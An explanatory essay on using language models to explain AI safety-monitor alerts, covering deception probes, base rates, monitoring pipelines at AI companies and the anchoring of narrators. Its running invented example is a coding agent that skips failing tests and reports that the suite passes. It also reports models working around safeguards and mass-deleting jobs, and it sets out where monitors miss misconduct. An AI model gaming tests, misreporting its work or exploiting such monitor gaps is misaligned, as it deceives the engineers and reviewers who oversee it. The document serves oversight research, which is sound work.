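# Risks of letting language models explain the alerts of AI safety monitors

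## What a safety monitor reports and what the language model adds

A safety monitor scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs of harm or misconduct. AI companies run monitors over chatbot conversations to catch people seeking help with weapons or cyberattacks. They also run them over the work of AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, to catch the agents themselves misbehaving. Many monitors return only a numerical score. A score above a set threshold counts as a flag, and some flags go to a reviewer, who reads the alert and decides what to do.

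A monitor's score alone gives a reviewer little to work with, so companies have a reason to ask a language model to explain it. The model is then the narrator, and the text it writes is the narration. But a language model can write a fluent explanation of a score without access to what produced it. It may add reasons that played no part in the score, and those reasons may change how much the reviewer trusts the alert.

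Take an invented case. A coding agent gets the job of repairing a payment program whose automated tests are failing. It fixes most of the faults, marks the two tests that still fail as "skipped", and reports to the engineer that the test suite now passes. A deception probe, a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activations, gives the transcript a score of 0.93. The threshold for review is 0.90. A language model receives the transcript and the score, and the reviewer reads this:

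> The monitor flagged this transcript because the agent disabled two failing tests and then reported that the suite passes. The agent appears to have known the repair was incomplete and hidden this to finish the task.

The paragraph is useful because it points to particular lines of the transcript, which a busy reviewer could check in a minute. The probe contributed only the number 0.93 to it.

### How a probe arrives at a score

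A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations, and later layers compute from those. A linear probe takes one such list, the activation vector h, multiplies each entry by a weight from a second list, w, and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, b, and passes the total through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

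score = σ(w·h + b)

With h = (1.2, −0.4, 2.0), w = (0.5, 1.0, 1.1) and b = 0.2, the total is 0.6 − 0.4 + 2.2 + 0.2 = 2.6, and σ(2.6) is 0.93. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is just as simple, which is much of the appeal of probes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate language model as the monitor takes about 8 billion. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives another reason to use probes. A model may learn to write innocuous text while it deceives, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss the deception.

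The weights come from examples. Engineers collect activations from texts that they have labelled deceptive or honest, and a training procedure adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels. Nobody writes a definition of deception into the probe. It picks up whatever separates the two piles, and there may be many such things. Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, separated deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90% accuracy on the best of their models, and they found between 20 and nearly 100 different directions in the activations that encoded the difference. (Their models were small by current standards, and the arguments concerned factual questions, so the accuracy need not carry over to an agent's transcript.)

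A monitor's training data sometimes doesn't determine what its score means. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a "truth probe" that engineers fit only on conversations where the task calls for honest answers. In all of those examples, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, so the probe might track either. In deceptive conversations the two answers differ, so the better the probe detects the true answer, the worse it detects the prescribed one. In one comparison, two probes that were both perfect on held-out honest examples scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same trials. A language model that writes "the monitor detected deception" is choosing one interpretation of the score, when even the probe's makers may be unable to tell which is correct.

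A probe scores each token, and the monitor has to combine thousands of these scores into one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared ways of combining them at Google DeepMind, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. A version that kept the highest point of a running average missed under 2% of them, but it also flagged 75% of a set of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their scores over 16 tokens during training, because otherwise one token with an unusually high activation could cause a whole exchange to be flagged. If the probe in the payment case keeps the maximum, its score of 0.93 may come from only a dozen tokens, and the alert does not record where in the transcript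 they are.

A text classifier reads words instead of activations. It is usually a language model that engineers have fine-tuned on labelled conversations to output a probability of harm, though a developer can also prompt a general-purpose model with a description of what to look for and have it answer yes or no. Reviewers can read the same text as the classifier, but when they check an alert from a probe, they are reading the transcript rather than the activations the probe used.

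### Calibration and base rates

A score of 0.93 means a 93% chance that the agent deceived somebody only if the monitor is calibrated in the statistical sense, so that about 93% of all transcripts scoring about 0.93 really do involve deception. The sigmoid only guarantees that the score is between 0 and 1. Engineers also use "calibrate" to mean setting a classifier's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set theirs at the point where the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. This determines how many alerts a company gets on ordinary traffic, but not how many of them are right.

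Even a probe that was well calibrated in training overstates the probability of misconduct when misconduct is rarer in use. Suppose half the training examples were deceptive and the probe's scores were accurate probabilities on that mixture. A deceptive transcript is then about 13 times as likely as an honest one to score 0.93 (0.93 divided by 0.07). If only 1 transcript in 1,000 is deceptive in use, the odds of deception before seeing the score are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 13 raises them to about 1 to 75, so a transcript that scores 0.93 has about a 1.3% probability of being deceptive.

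The same arithmetic governs the reviewer's whole queue. Let a monitor catch 90% of misconduct (its recall) and wrongly flag 1% of innocent transcripts (its false-positive rate), and let 1 transcript in 1,000 contain misconduct. Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones. The queue holds 1,089 flags, of which about 8% are true. In general, with recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate p, the true share is

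rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

A narrator that presents every flag as misconduct would therefore be wrong eleven times out of twelve. The payment alert scored 0.93, just above its threshold, so it is probably weaker evidence than the average flag.

The detection figures in this example are realistic. The linear probes that Kramár and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts and caught 86 to 89% of short attacks. The base rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. In the system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1% of flags would be true. Even at 1 in 1,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be true.

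Real searches can be even more lopsided. While investigating cases in which its models had reached outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass flagged 9.2 million. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed those, and the scan turned up the four incidents that the company already knew about. No team of people could have read that many flagged transcripts, and volumes like this are much of the reason for putting language models between the monitor and the reviewer.

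### Monitors in use in 2026

Most scores never reach a person. In the systems described here, software acts on them automatically, so no one needs a written explanation. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two outputs. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. Google's work has contributed to probes that now protect public versions of Gemini. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested allows inputs with low scores, treats those with high scores as attacks, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a language model to judge. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes scanning certain conversations and blocking unsafe outputs in real time. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, OpenAI's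 new safeguards include activation classifiers that pause a response while a separate check decides whether to block it.

When a monitor watches a company's own agents, its alerts go to people. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual set-up, in which monitor models read transcripts after the fact and flag suspicious ones for human reviewers to judge. Some monitoring now happens live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

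Anthropic described how flagged transcripts reach human reviewers in the alignment risk update it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The two monitors are themselves language models, and each flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it covered. For the monitor that reads both prompts and completions, a second stage discards 95% of the flags. A summarization tool then condenses the rest and gives a researcher about 30 transcript summaries a week. Across the whole pipeline, researchers review about 50 agent runs a week by hand. The company's August risk report covers the system in more detail, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it, gives the same weekly figure for manual review over the summer.

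Language models therefore already decide much of what a reviewer reads about a flag, but how well they do it is harder to judge. Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise (a staged attack) to a day's traffic, and the second stage of its monitoring pipeline surfaced four. That stage also missed two real incidents in which the model had mass-deleted computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both. The company read some of its monitors' written reasoning and judged it "reasonably faithful", but it gave no measurement, and its update includes no error rate for the summaries. GovAI's five recommendations for better reporting include disclosing the share of test attacks that reach human review, but none concerns the accuracy of what the reviewer reads. The summaries in Anthropic's pipeline follow from monitors that read text, whereas the narrator in the payment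 alert has less information to work from because it is putting a probe's score into words.

### Why people want narration

The case for narration is strong, first because it saves reviewers time. Agents work on some tasks for hours or days, and a reviewer who read every transcript in full would get through very few. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys the same problem on online platforms, where human moderators face more cases than they can handle and policies that are hard to apply consistently. It describes language models that support the moderator's judgment by summarising long threads and drafting explanations based on the policy.

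A bare score is also almost useless for deciding whether a monitor has made a mistake. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector trained on hate speech that fires on harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. If the alert says only "hate speech" and does not mark the passage responsible, the reviewer has to guess. The paper's remedy is to build the detector from named parts, such as "making a threat", and combine them with explicit rules. Each alert then comes with the rule that triggered it, rather than a language model's explanation.

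Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that people can intervene well only if they understand enough to recognise when they should. They list explainability among the possible prerequisites and warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

Reviewers without good explanations can wrongly dismiss alerts. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some flags on flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company does not blame missing explanations for this. Still, a reviewer who knows that eleven in twelve flags are false will be inclined to dismiss the next one, and a good explanation might stop them. A bad explanation could cause the opposite error through automation bias,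 the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the score, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. Explanations are often both, but a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether a plausible explanation is faithful.

Suppose the payment program's test files include made-up customer emails, and in one of them a fraudster poses as a bank employee. The agent opens that file while it works. The probe's scores peak on the fraudster's lines and are unremarkable where the agent skips the tests and writes its report. This kind of failure is known. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* distinguishes probes that detect worrying behaviour from probes that merely flag harmless role-play. The narration is then plausible but unfaithful. It correctly describes the two skipped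 tests and where they occur, as a reviewer can confirm, but they had almost nothing to do with the score of 0.93.

The narration does harm even though it led the reviewer to a real problem. The narrator found the problem by reading the transcript, but the probe gets the credit. The reviewer will therefore trust the probe's next flag a little more, and the engineers will not learn that their deception probe reacts to fictional fraudsters. The narration's last sentence is worse. It claims that the agent knew the repair was incomplete and hid this in order to finish the task, but neither the transcript nor the score supports this claim about motive. This is confabulation, which means producing specific content that has no basis in the source.

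A faithful narration would have read something like "the score comes from sixteen tokens in a sample email". That would help the engineers a great deal, but it might also lead a hurried reviewer to close the alert without seeing the skipped tests, so faithfulness alone does not guarantee a good decision. A reviewer needs to know both what set off the monitor and whether anything is wrong in the transcript. The narration in the payment case presents an answer to the second question as an answer to the first.

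### What the narrator can see

How faithful an explanation can be depends on what information the language model receives. In the simplest arrangement, used in the payment case, the model receives only the flagged text and the score. It can describe the text accurately, but anything it writes about the cause of the score is a guess.

Engineers can add feature attributions, which are numbers that show how much each input feature raised or lowered the score. SHAP is the most common method for computing them. In the payment case, the sample email might get a large positive number and the skipped tests a number near zero, so the narrator would receive the true cause of the alert. The narrator would still have to turn the list into prose without leaving out the sample email or inventing a motive to explain it.

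A more ambitious design gives the narrator the activations themselves. Verbalizers, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, receive the same input as the probe. But an activation vector h contains far more information than the probe uses, so a description of h could be entirely accurate and still omit the part that w picks out.

Some classifiers explain their own verdicts instead of relying on a separate language model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for instance, is an open model that reasons from a written policy to a decision. Its written reasoning may not be what determined the verdict, even though the same model produced both. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

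## Explaining a score from the flagged text alone

The narrator in the payment case worked from only the transcript and the score. An engineer could set this up in an afternoon because it requires no access to the probe's weights or the agent's activations. But the model's paragraph can't explain the score, however capable the model is.

### Two probes with the same score

Suppose the company has two deception probes, trained on different examples. Probe A is the one described earlier, which reacts to the wording of the fraudster's email. Probe B's scores peak where the agent edits the test file to skip two tests. Both probes give the payment transcript a score of 0.93.

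The narrator receives exactly the same input whether probe A or probe B produced the score. It will therefore write the same paragraph in both cases or, if its word choice is partly random, choose among the same possible paragraphs with the same probabilities. The paragraph in the example attributes the score to the skipped tests, which is correct for probe B and wrong for probe A. The narrator can't tell from this input which cause is the real one, so its explanation is a guess even when it is correct.

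Seeing only the text and the score limits how accurate any narrator can be. Suppose that 70% of the probes that would give this transcript 0.93 react to the skipped tests and 30% react to the email. The narrator does best by naming the skipped tests every time, which is right 70% of the time. A cleverer model can get closer to that limit but can't pass it. The reviewer can't tell which explanations are wrong, because the narrator writes the same paragraph either way. The narrator would guess better if it also had a note on the probe's training data or its past false alarms.

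The argument assumes that two monitors can reach the same score in different ways. Some research on explanations assumes the opposite. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses the "model assumption", which Jacovi and Goldberg described in 2020: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Even if that held for models that agree on every input, it wouldn't rule out this case, because probes A and B need to agree on only one transcript. A linear probe adds up thousands of products, and many different combinations of products add up to 2.6, which the sigmoid turns into 0.93.

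Real probes differ in what they react to, as the two truth probes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* showed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the choice of contrasting instructions used in training accounted for about 71% of the variance in probe performance. The most direct evidence that something like probe A exists comes from *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on AI misalignment. Its stress tests ran published deception probes on honest responses that looked deceptive. The model was being sarcastic, playing a medieval peasant, repeating a deceptive line as an actor in rehearsal, or translating one. The probes often produced high false-positive rates. A coding agent that opens a file containing a fraudster's email is in much the same position as the model translating a deceptive line.

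*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. A reviewer who believed the payment narration would expect the score to fall if the agent had left the two tests switched on, and to stay the same if someone deleted the email, but both predictions are wrong for probe A.

Language models can pass on a cause if they have been given one, but a monitor's score of 0.93 comes without one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), models played a game that involved a secret choice. When the choice was sampled at random and written into the conversation, the models later justified whatever choice they found there. When the conversation also included a reason for the choice, the models gave that reason.

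### A second opinion with the wrong label

A supporter of narration could accept all of this and reply that the reviewer cares less about what happened inside the probe than about whether the agent misled the engineer. A capable language model that has read the whole transcript may well judge that better than the probe does, and the model did find the two skipped tests. On this view, the model's paragraph is a useful second opinion, and its main fault is its opening, "The monitor flagged this transcript because".

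The reply is good, and anyone who makes it concedes the main point. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the same distinction between generating a rationale and explaining a decision, and credits language models only with generating rationales.

The nearest evidence on how well language models judge and explain flagged text comes from computer security, where they already read alerts about possible intrusions. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports that when models correctly spotted an attack, their explanations tended to capture its key steps without adding false details. The same models also mistook a lot of harmless activity for attacks, apparently because they reacted to odd file or process names and to high volumes of activity.

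*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) put a language model between the alerts and the analysts and let it close the ones it thought were false. It closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from roughly 33 a day to 3. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which the evidence on display included a real attack. Of 39 attacks that the monitors had detected, 12 to 17 vanished from the analysts' queue altogether. An opinion like that is well worth having next to an alert, but a company shouldn't let it close alerts unchecked. (An agent's transcript is also a different thing to read from a list of network events, so the error rates may not carry over.)

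The label also affects what the narrator is free to write. A narrator asked for a second opinion can answer that nothing is wrong, which is usually correct in a queue where eleven flags in twelve are false. Asking it to explain the flag discourages that answer, because the request implies that the transcript contains something to explain.

### Asking for reasons that don't exist

Language models can argue well for things that are false. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. They took 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense, picked the second-best answer to each, and had language models explain why it was correct. Crowdworkers rated how convincing the wrong answer was, choosing 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's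 explanations, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three increases were statistically significant.

Before anyone had read an explanation, ratings in the GPT-4 group were 0.7 to 0.8 lower than in the other two groups. Language models that rated the answers gave the same starting scores in all three groups, so the gap probably came from the human raters. Because its ratings started lower, GPT-4 had more room to raise them, so the comparison between the three models doesn't mean much.

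The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo look for ten persuasion strategies in the explanations. On the commonsense questions, 79 to 90% of explanations played up the advantages of the wrong answer over its rivals, and 67 to 79% used evidence selectively. On a second set of problems, which asked whether a sentence follows from a text, more than 90% of explanations changed the question. In one example, the text describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into the water, and the sentence says that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The sentence plainly follows, but GPT-4 had to defend the label "neutral", meaning that the sentence neither follows from the text nor contradicts it. It argued that the sentence was accurate but not a comprehensive summary.

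The prompts told the models to "convince the audience" that the wrong answer was "definitely correct" and to say why the others were wrong. For the commonsense questions, the models also had to avoid acknowledging that any other answer was possible. Some of the strategies in the count are close to paraphrases of those instructions. Ajwani and colleagues note that other prompts gave similar results as long as they told the model to convince. No one would write such a prompt for an alert queue, so the experiment shows what models can do when told to persuade, but not what they do when simply asked for an explanation. Some later work has the same limitation, including *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), whose prompts require a rationale for one side "no matter what".

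Still, a request can determine which side a model argues without mentioning persuasion. *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark of false mathematical statements, reports that the small model Qwen3-4B tried to prove false statements when told to, but switched to attempting the opposite, true statements in 97.7% of cases when the request was reversed. Asking a model to explain why the monitor flagged a text likewise tells it which side to argue.

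*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the test closest to a neutral request for an explanation. Fifteen language models compared pairs of AI responses, chose the better one and gave their reasons. The experimenter then calmly told each model that it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false report in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. In one pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 called Response A unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused, clear and relevant after being told it had preferred A.

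Wu then repeated the test with the models' original reasoning removed from the conversation, leaving only their choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly easier to fool, although six still objected almost every time. A narrator's situation is closer to this second version, because a probe leaves no written reasoning that could contradict an invented reason. The narrator has even less information, since Wu's models could still see which response they had picked.

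A prompt can also allow a model to give no explanation. *EVADE* (2025), a method for finding mislabelled data, prompts a model for every reason why a label holds, but lets it give none if the label seems false. A narrator's prompt could easily include the same option.

None of these experiments gives a model a false alert from a safety monitor and asks it in neutral terms to explain the alert. The models tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026. It is unknown how often a current model would invent a reason for a false alert and how often it would object.

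### The pull of a displayed score

A second opinion is most useful when whoever gives it hasn't heard the first. In the payment case, the narrator's prompt included the score, 0.93, along with the transcript. There is good evidence that a number in the prompt can shift a language model's judgment, an effect psychologists call anchoring in people.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of language models that grade text ("judges"). Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The baseline prompt contained the task, the text and the grading criteria. The anchored prompt also described the text as a revision and included the attempt number and a prior score. The researchers didn't tell the judges that this score was a random number below 4 and so carried no information about the text. A third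 prompt added only that the text was a revision. The three conditions took 192,000 calls in total.

| Judge | Change in average grade | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
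| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The effect on grades is clear for the first five models, barely detectable for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3, and indistinguishable from zero for Llama 3.1. The two rises in the pass rate are also indistinguishable from zero. Model size doesn't predict the effect, since within the Llama family grades changed most for the smallest model. Grades fell by about 0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews, the closest of the four to a coding agent's transcript.

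The presence of a prior score seems to matter more than its value. On one creative-writing task, chosen because it showed a strong effect, GPT-4.1 gave the text a 5 with 93% probability when it saw no prior score. When it saw a prior score, it almost always gave a 4, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. If alerts work the same way, a score of 0.91 would influence the narrator about as much as a score of 0.99.

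Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their design. The added lines held more than a number, and a judge might mark a text down just because it is on its fourth attempt. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a tighter control. They put a sentence about a slot machine before 100 estimation questions and compared versions that contained a number with versions that had a string of Xs in its place. The answers of all four models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters each, moved towards the number. The shift ranged from 2% to 20% of the span of possible answers and occurred with high numbers as well as low ones. The result for high numbers matters because a flag is a high score, and Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low ones.

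A language model that explains an alert without using the monitor's score discards some evidence, but the reviewer already has that score. If the explanation also relies on it, the reviewer counts the same evidence twice.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much seeing the scores can reduce the accuracy of a narrator's reports. In the earlier queue of 1,089 flags, 90 were true. Suppose a narrator that hasn't seen the scores reports misconduct in 80% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. That is 72 true reports and about 100 false ones, so 42% of its reports are correct. If seeing the scores leads it to report misconduct in 95% of the true flags and half of the false ones, it makes about 86 true reports and 500 false ones. Only 15% of its reports are then correct, compared with 8% of the flags in the original queue.

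Something similar happens when language models review code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable, and added a sentence stating that an automated security analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable samples with the VULNERABLE label than with the SAFE one. It also flagged 32 points more of the harmless samples, so the label made it readier to flag code but no better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code. Models in the study often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw, which is the failure one would fear in a narrator. The effect isn't universal. It was about 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.2 caught 9 points fewer of the vulnerable samples when they were labeled VULNERABLE.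 The prompt also limited explanations to ten words, which left the models little room to reason.

A label may change a model's stated reasons even when the verdict stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small models compare summaries with and without labels giving their purported source, and found the explanations heavily rewritten when the verdict was unchanged. The size of the effect is doubtful because the explanations scored 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite), where two unrelated texts would score about 0.5.

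The best evidence on the other side comes from *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026). Its models also audited code, but with an analysis tool's notes about particular operations, some of them false. False alarms, such as a claim that a check was missing, did not significantly lower accuracy in any of eleven model configurations, which included 2026 models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. One DeepSeek model was even more accurate on repaired code with false alarms (79%) than with true notes about the same operations (67%). It went to the line in question, found the check and cleared the code. False assurances did more damage, and a note claiming that a missing check was present cut the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points, because the models tended to accept the note without checking the code.

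The models' success at checking alarms in this experiment doesn't show that false flags are harmless, because the alarms named an operation and so told the model where to look. A score of 0.93 doesn't identify an operation, so a narrator can't refute it by finding a line of code. In that respect, it is closer to the bare VULNERABLE label that swayed Claude in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues. Liu and Gao's result is therefore more reassuring for monitors that point to a passage than for those that give only a score. It is also a reason to be wary of alerts that include reassurances, such as a note that another monitor found no sign of sabotage.

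More capable models won't necessarily be immune. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four families on management decisions and found strong anchoring that longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce. Telling the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested for it, but with so few questions the result fell just short of significance. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) reports that visible labels moved the scores of stronger judges more than those of weaker ones. It notes that this doesn't necessarily show greater bias, because a stronger judge may be better at noticing when a label is wrong.

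Telling the model to ignore the score only sometimes works. In a second experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 wrong labels alongside messages from a compliance system, which cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%. A warning to disregard such information removed the drop, but the same warning made no useful difference on a numerical grading task.

The surer remedy is to withhold the score, since a narrator doesn't need it to judge a transcript. The software can show the score and the narrator's judgment side by side afterwards. If the narrator must see the score, it should record its own judgment first. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a language model tended to stick with an earlier answer if that answer was its own. When the answer was attributed to another model, showing it made no significant difference. The model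 changed its mind 33% of the time with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden. This is also some evidence that a verdict from another source doesn't always anchor a model's judgment.

Hiding the score doesn't make the narrator fully independent. The transcript can still sway it, since Tapwal and colleagues found that wordier or more assertive text shifted both verdicts and reasons. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models may agree because they share training data or methods, so their agreement isn't independent verification. When Claude reviews transcripts of Claude, as it does at Anthropic, the narrator may find the agent's excuses reasonable for the same reasons the agent did.

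## Turning feature attributions into prose

A table of feature attributions would have shown the narrator whether the fraudster's email or the skipped tests had raised the score. A program can also check much of what the narrator writes against the numbers in the table.

### How SHAP divides up a score

The attribution method SHAP starts from a baseline, the monitor's average output over a sample of ordinary cases. It divides the difference between the baseline and the actual score among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

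Suppose engineers blank out parts of the payment transcript and rerun the monitor. The score is 0.05 with both the email and the skipped tests missing, 0.85 with only the email present, 0.09 with only the skipped tests present, and 0.93 with both. The email adds 0.80 if it goes in first and 0.84 if it goes in second, so its SHAP value is 0.82. The skipped tests add 0.04 or 0.08, which averages 0.06. Together the two values make 0.88, exactly the gap between 0.05 and 0.93. (SHAP software usually fills in values from the sample of ordinary cases instead of blanks.)

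For a linear monitor, the order of the features makes no difference, and a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For example, a linear monitor might count three things in an agent's log, with the weights below and a constant of −2.2.

| Feature | This run | Average run | Weight | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-related phrases in opened files | 8 | 1 | 0.8 | +5.6 |
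| Test runs before the final report | 5 | 3 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Skipped tests | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |

A run with average counts has a total of −2.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.08. The SHAP values add 5.1, which raises the total to 2.6 and the score to 0.93. An engineer could see from the top row that this monitor has a fault. Its score depends on what is in the files and hardly at all on the skipped tests.

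### Scoring a narration by hand

Given this table, a narrator might write:

> The monitor flagged this run mainly because the agent skipped two tests. The score rose further because the agent ran the tests five times before reporting, which suggests repeated attempts to force a pass. Eight fraud-related phrases in the files it opened added slightly to the score.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed three measures for text like this. Value accuracy is the share of stated feature values that match the table. Sign accuracy is the share of features that the narration correctly describes as raising or lowering the score. Rank accuracy is the share of features that the narration ranks correctly by absolute SHAP value.

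All three counts in the narration are correct, so its value accuracy is 100%. It correctly says that the skipped tests and the phrases raised the score, but it is wrong about the test runs, which lowered it, so sign accuracy is 67%. It correctly ranks the test runs second but swaps the other two features, so rank accuracy is 33%. A swap always puts two features in the wrong place, which makes rank accuracy seem stricter than the other measures. The low rank accuracy is justified here because the swap hides the monitor's fault.

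Each measure is the percentage of a narration's statements that are correct. A narration that mentions only one feature and describes it correctly therefore scores 100%, so researchers have to record separately whether the narration mentions the important features.

None of the measures covers the remark about attempts to force a pass. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such a remark an assumption, meaning general knowledge that the narrator adds to explain why a feature mattered. Their example is that football fouls hurt a team's chance of an award because people dislike aggressive play. The attribution table contains nothing that would confirm or refute an assumption. The researchers requested assumptions in their prompt because such remarks make the text more readable. They tried to screen them automatically by measuring how improbable each sentence was according to a language model. This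 worked on isolated sentences, where 42 of 47 assumptions became more improbable after the researchers rewrote them to be unreasonable, but it gave no consistent signal on whole narrations that models wrote from falsified tables. In an alert, the assumptions are likely to concern the agent's motives, which are what a reviewer most needs to check.

A second language model reads the narration without seeing the SHAP values and lists the value, direction and rank that the text gives each feature. A program then compares this list with the original table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that this method caught all 60 narrations that a model had written from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones.

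### Four hundred unfavourable decisions

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, applied these measures to decisions about people. They trained a prediction model on each of four public datasets and took 100 unfavourable decisions from each. The decisions were to refuse a loan in Germany, deny a promotion at a Saudi company, send a Portuguese pupil to remedial classes, or reject an applicant to an American law school. (Only the loan refusals follow directly from what the model predicted. The researchers attached the other decisions to predictions that someone would quit, fail the school year or fail the bar exam.)

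Five language models then explained every decision to the person affected. Their prompt described the data and what SHAP values mean. It also gave the person's profile, comparison figures for people who had received the favourable decision, the predicted probability, the threshold, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The models had to explain how each of the three features had raised or lowered the predicted probability. They could use at most 250 words and could not quote SHAP values. A version of Grok, whose developer had made none of the five models, extracted the claims from these explanations. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

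| Narrator | Value accuracy (%) | Sign accuracy (%) | Rank accuracy (%) | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | $7.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | $4.00 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | $0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | $0.30 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | $0.10 |

All five models copied values well. They differed much more in how accurately they stated direction, even though the sign is also in the prompt and only has to be copied. Each narration states three directions, so if errors were independent, a sign accuracy of 71.2% would mean that about 64% of narrations had at least one direction reversed. At 98.6% accuracy, about 4% would.

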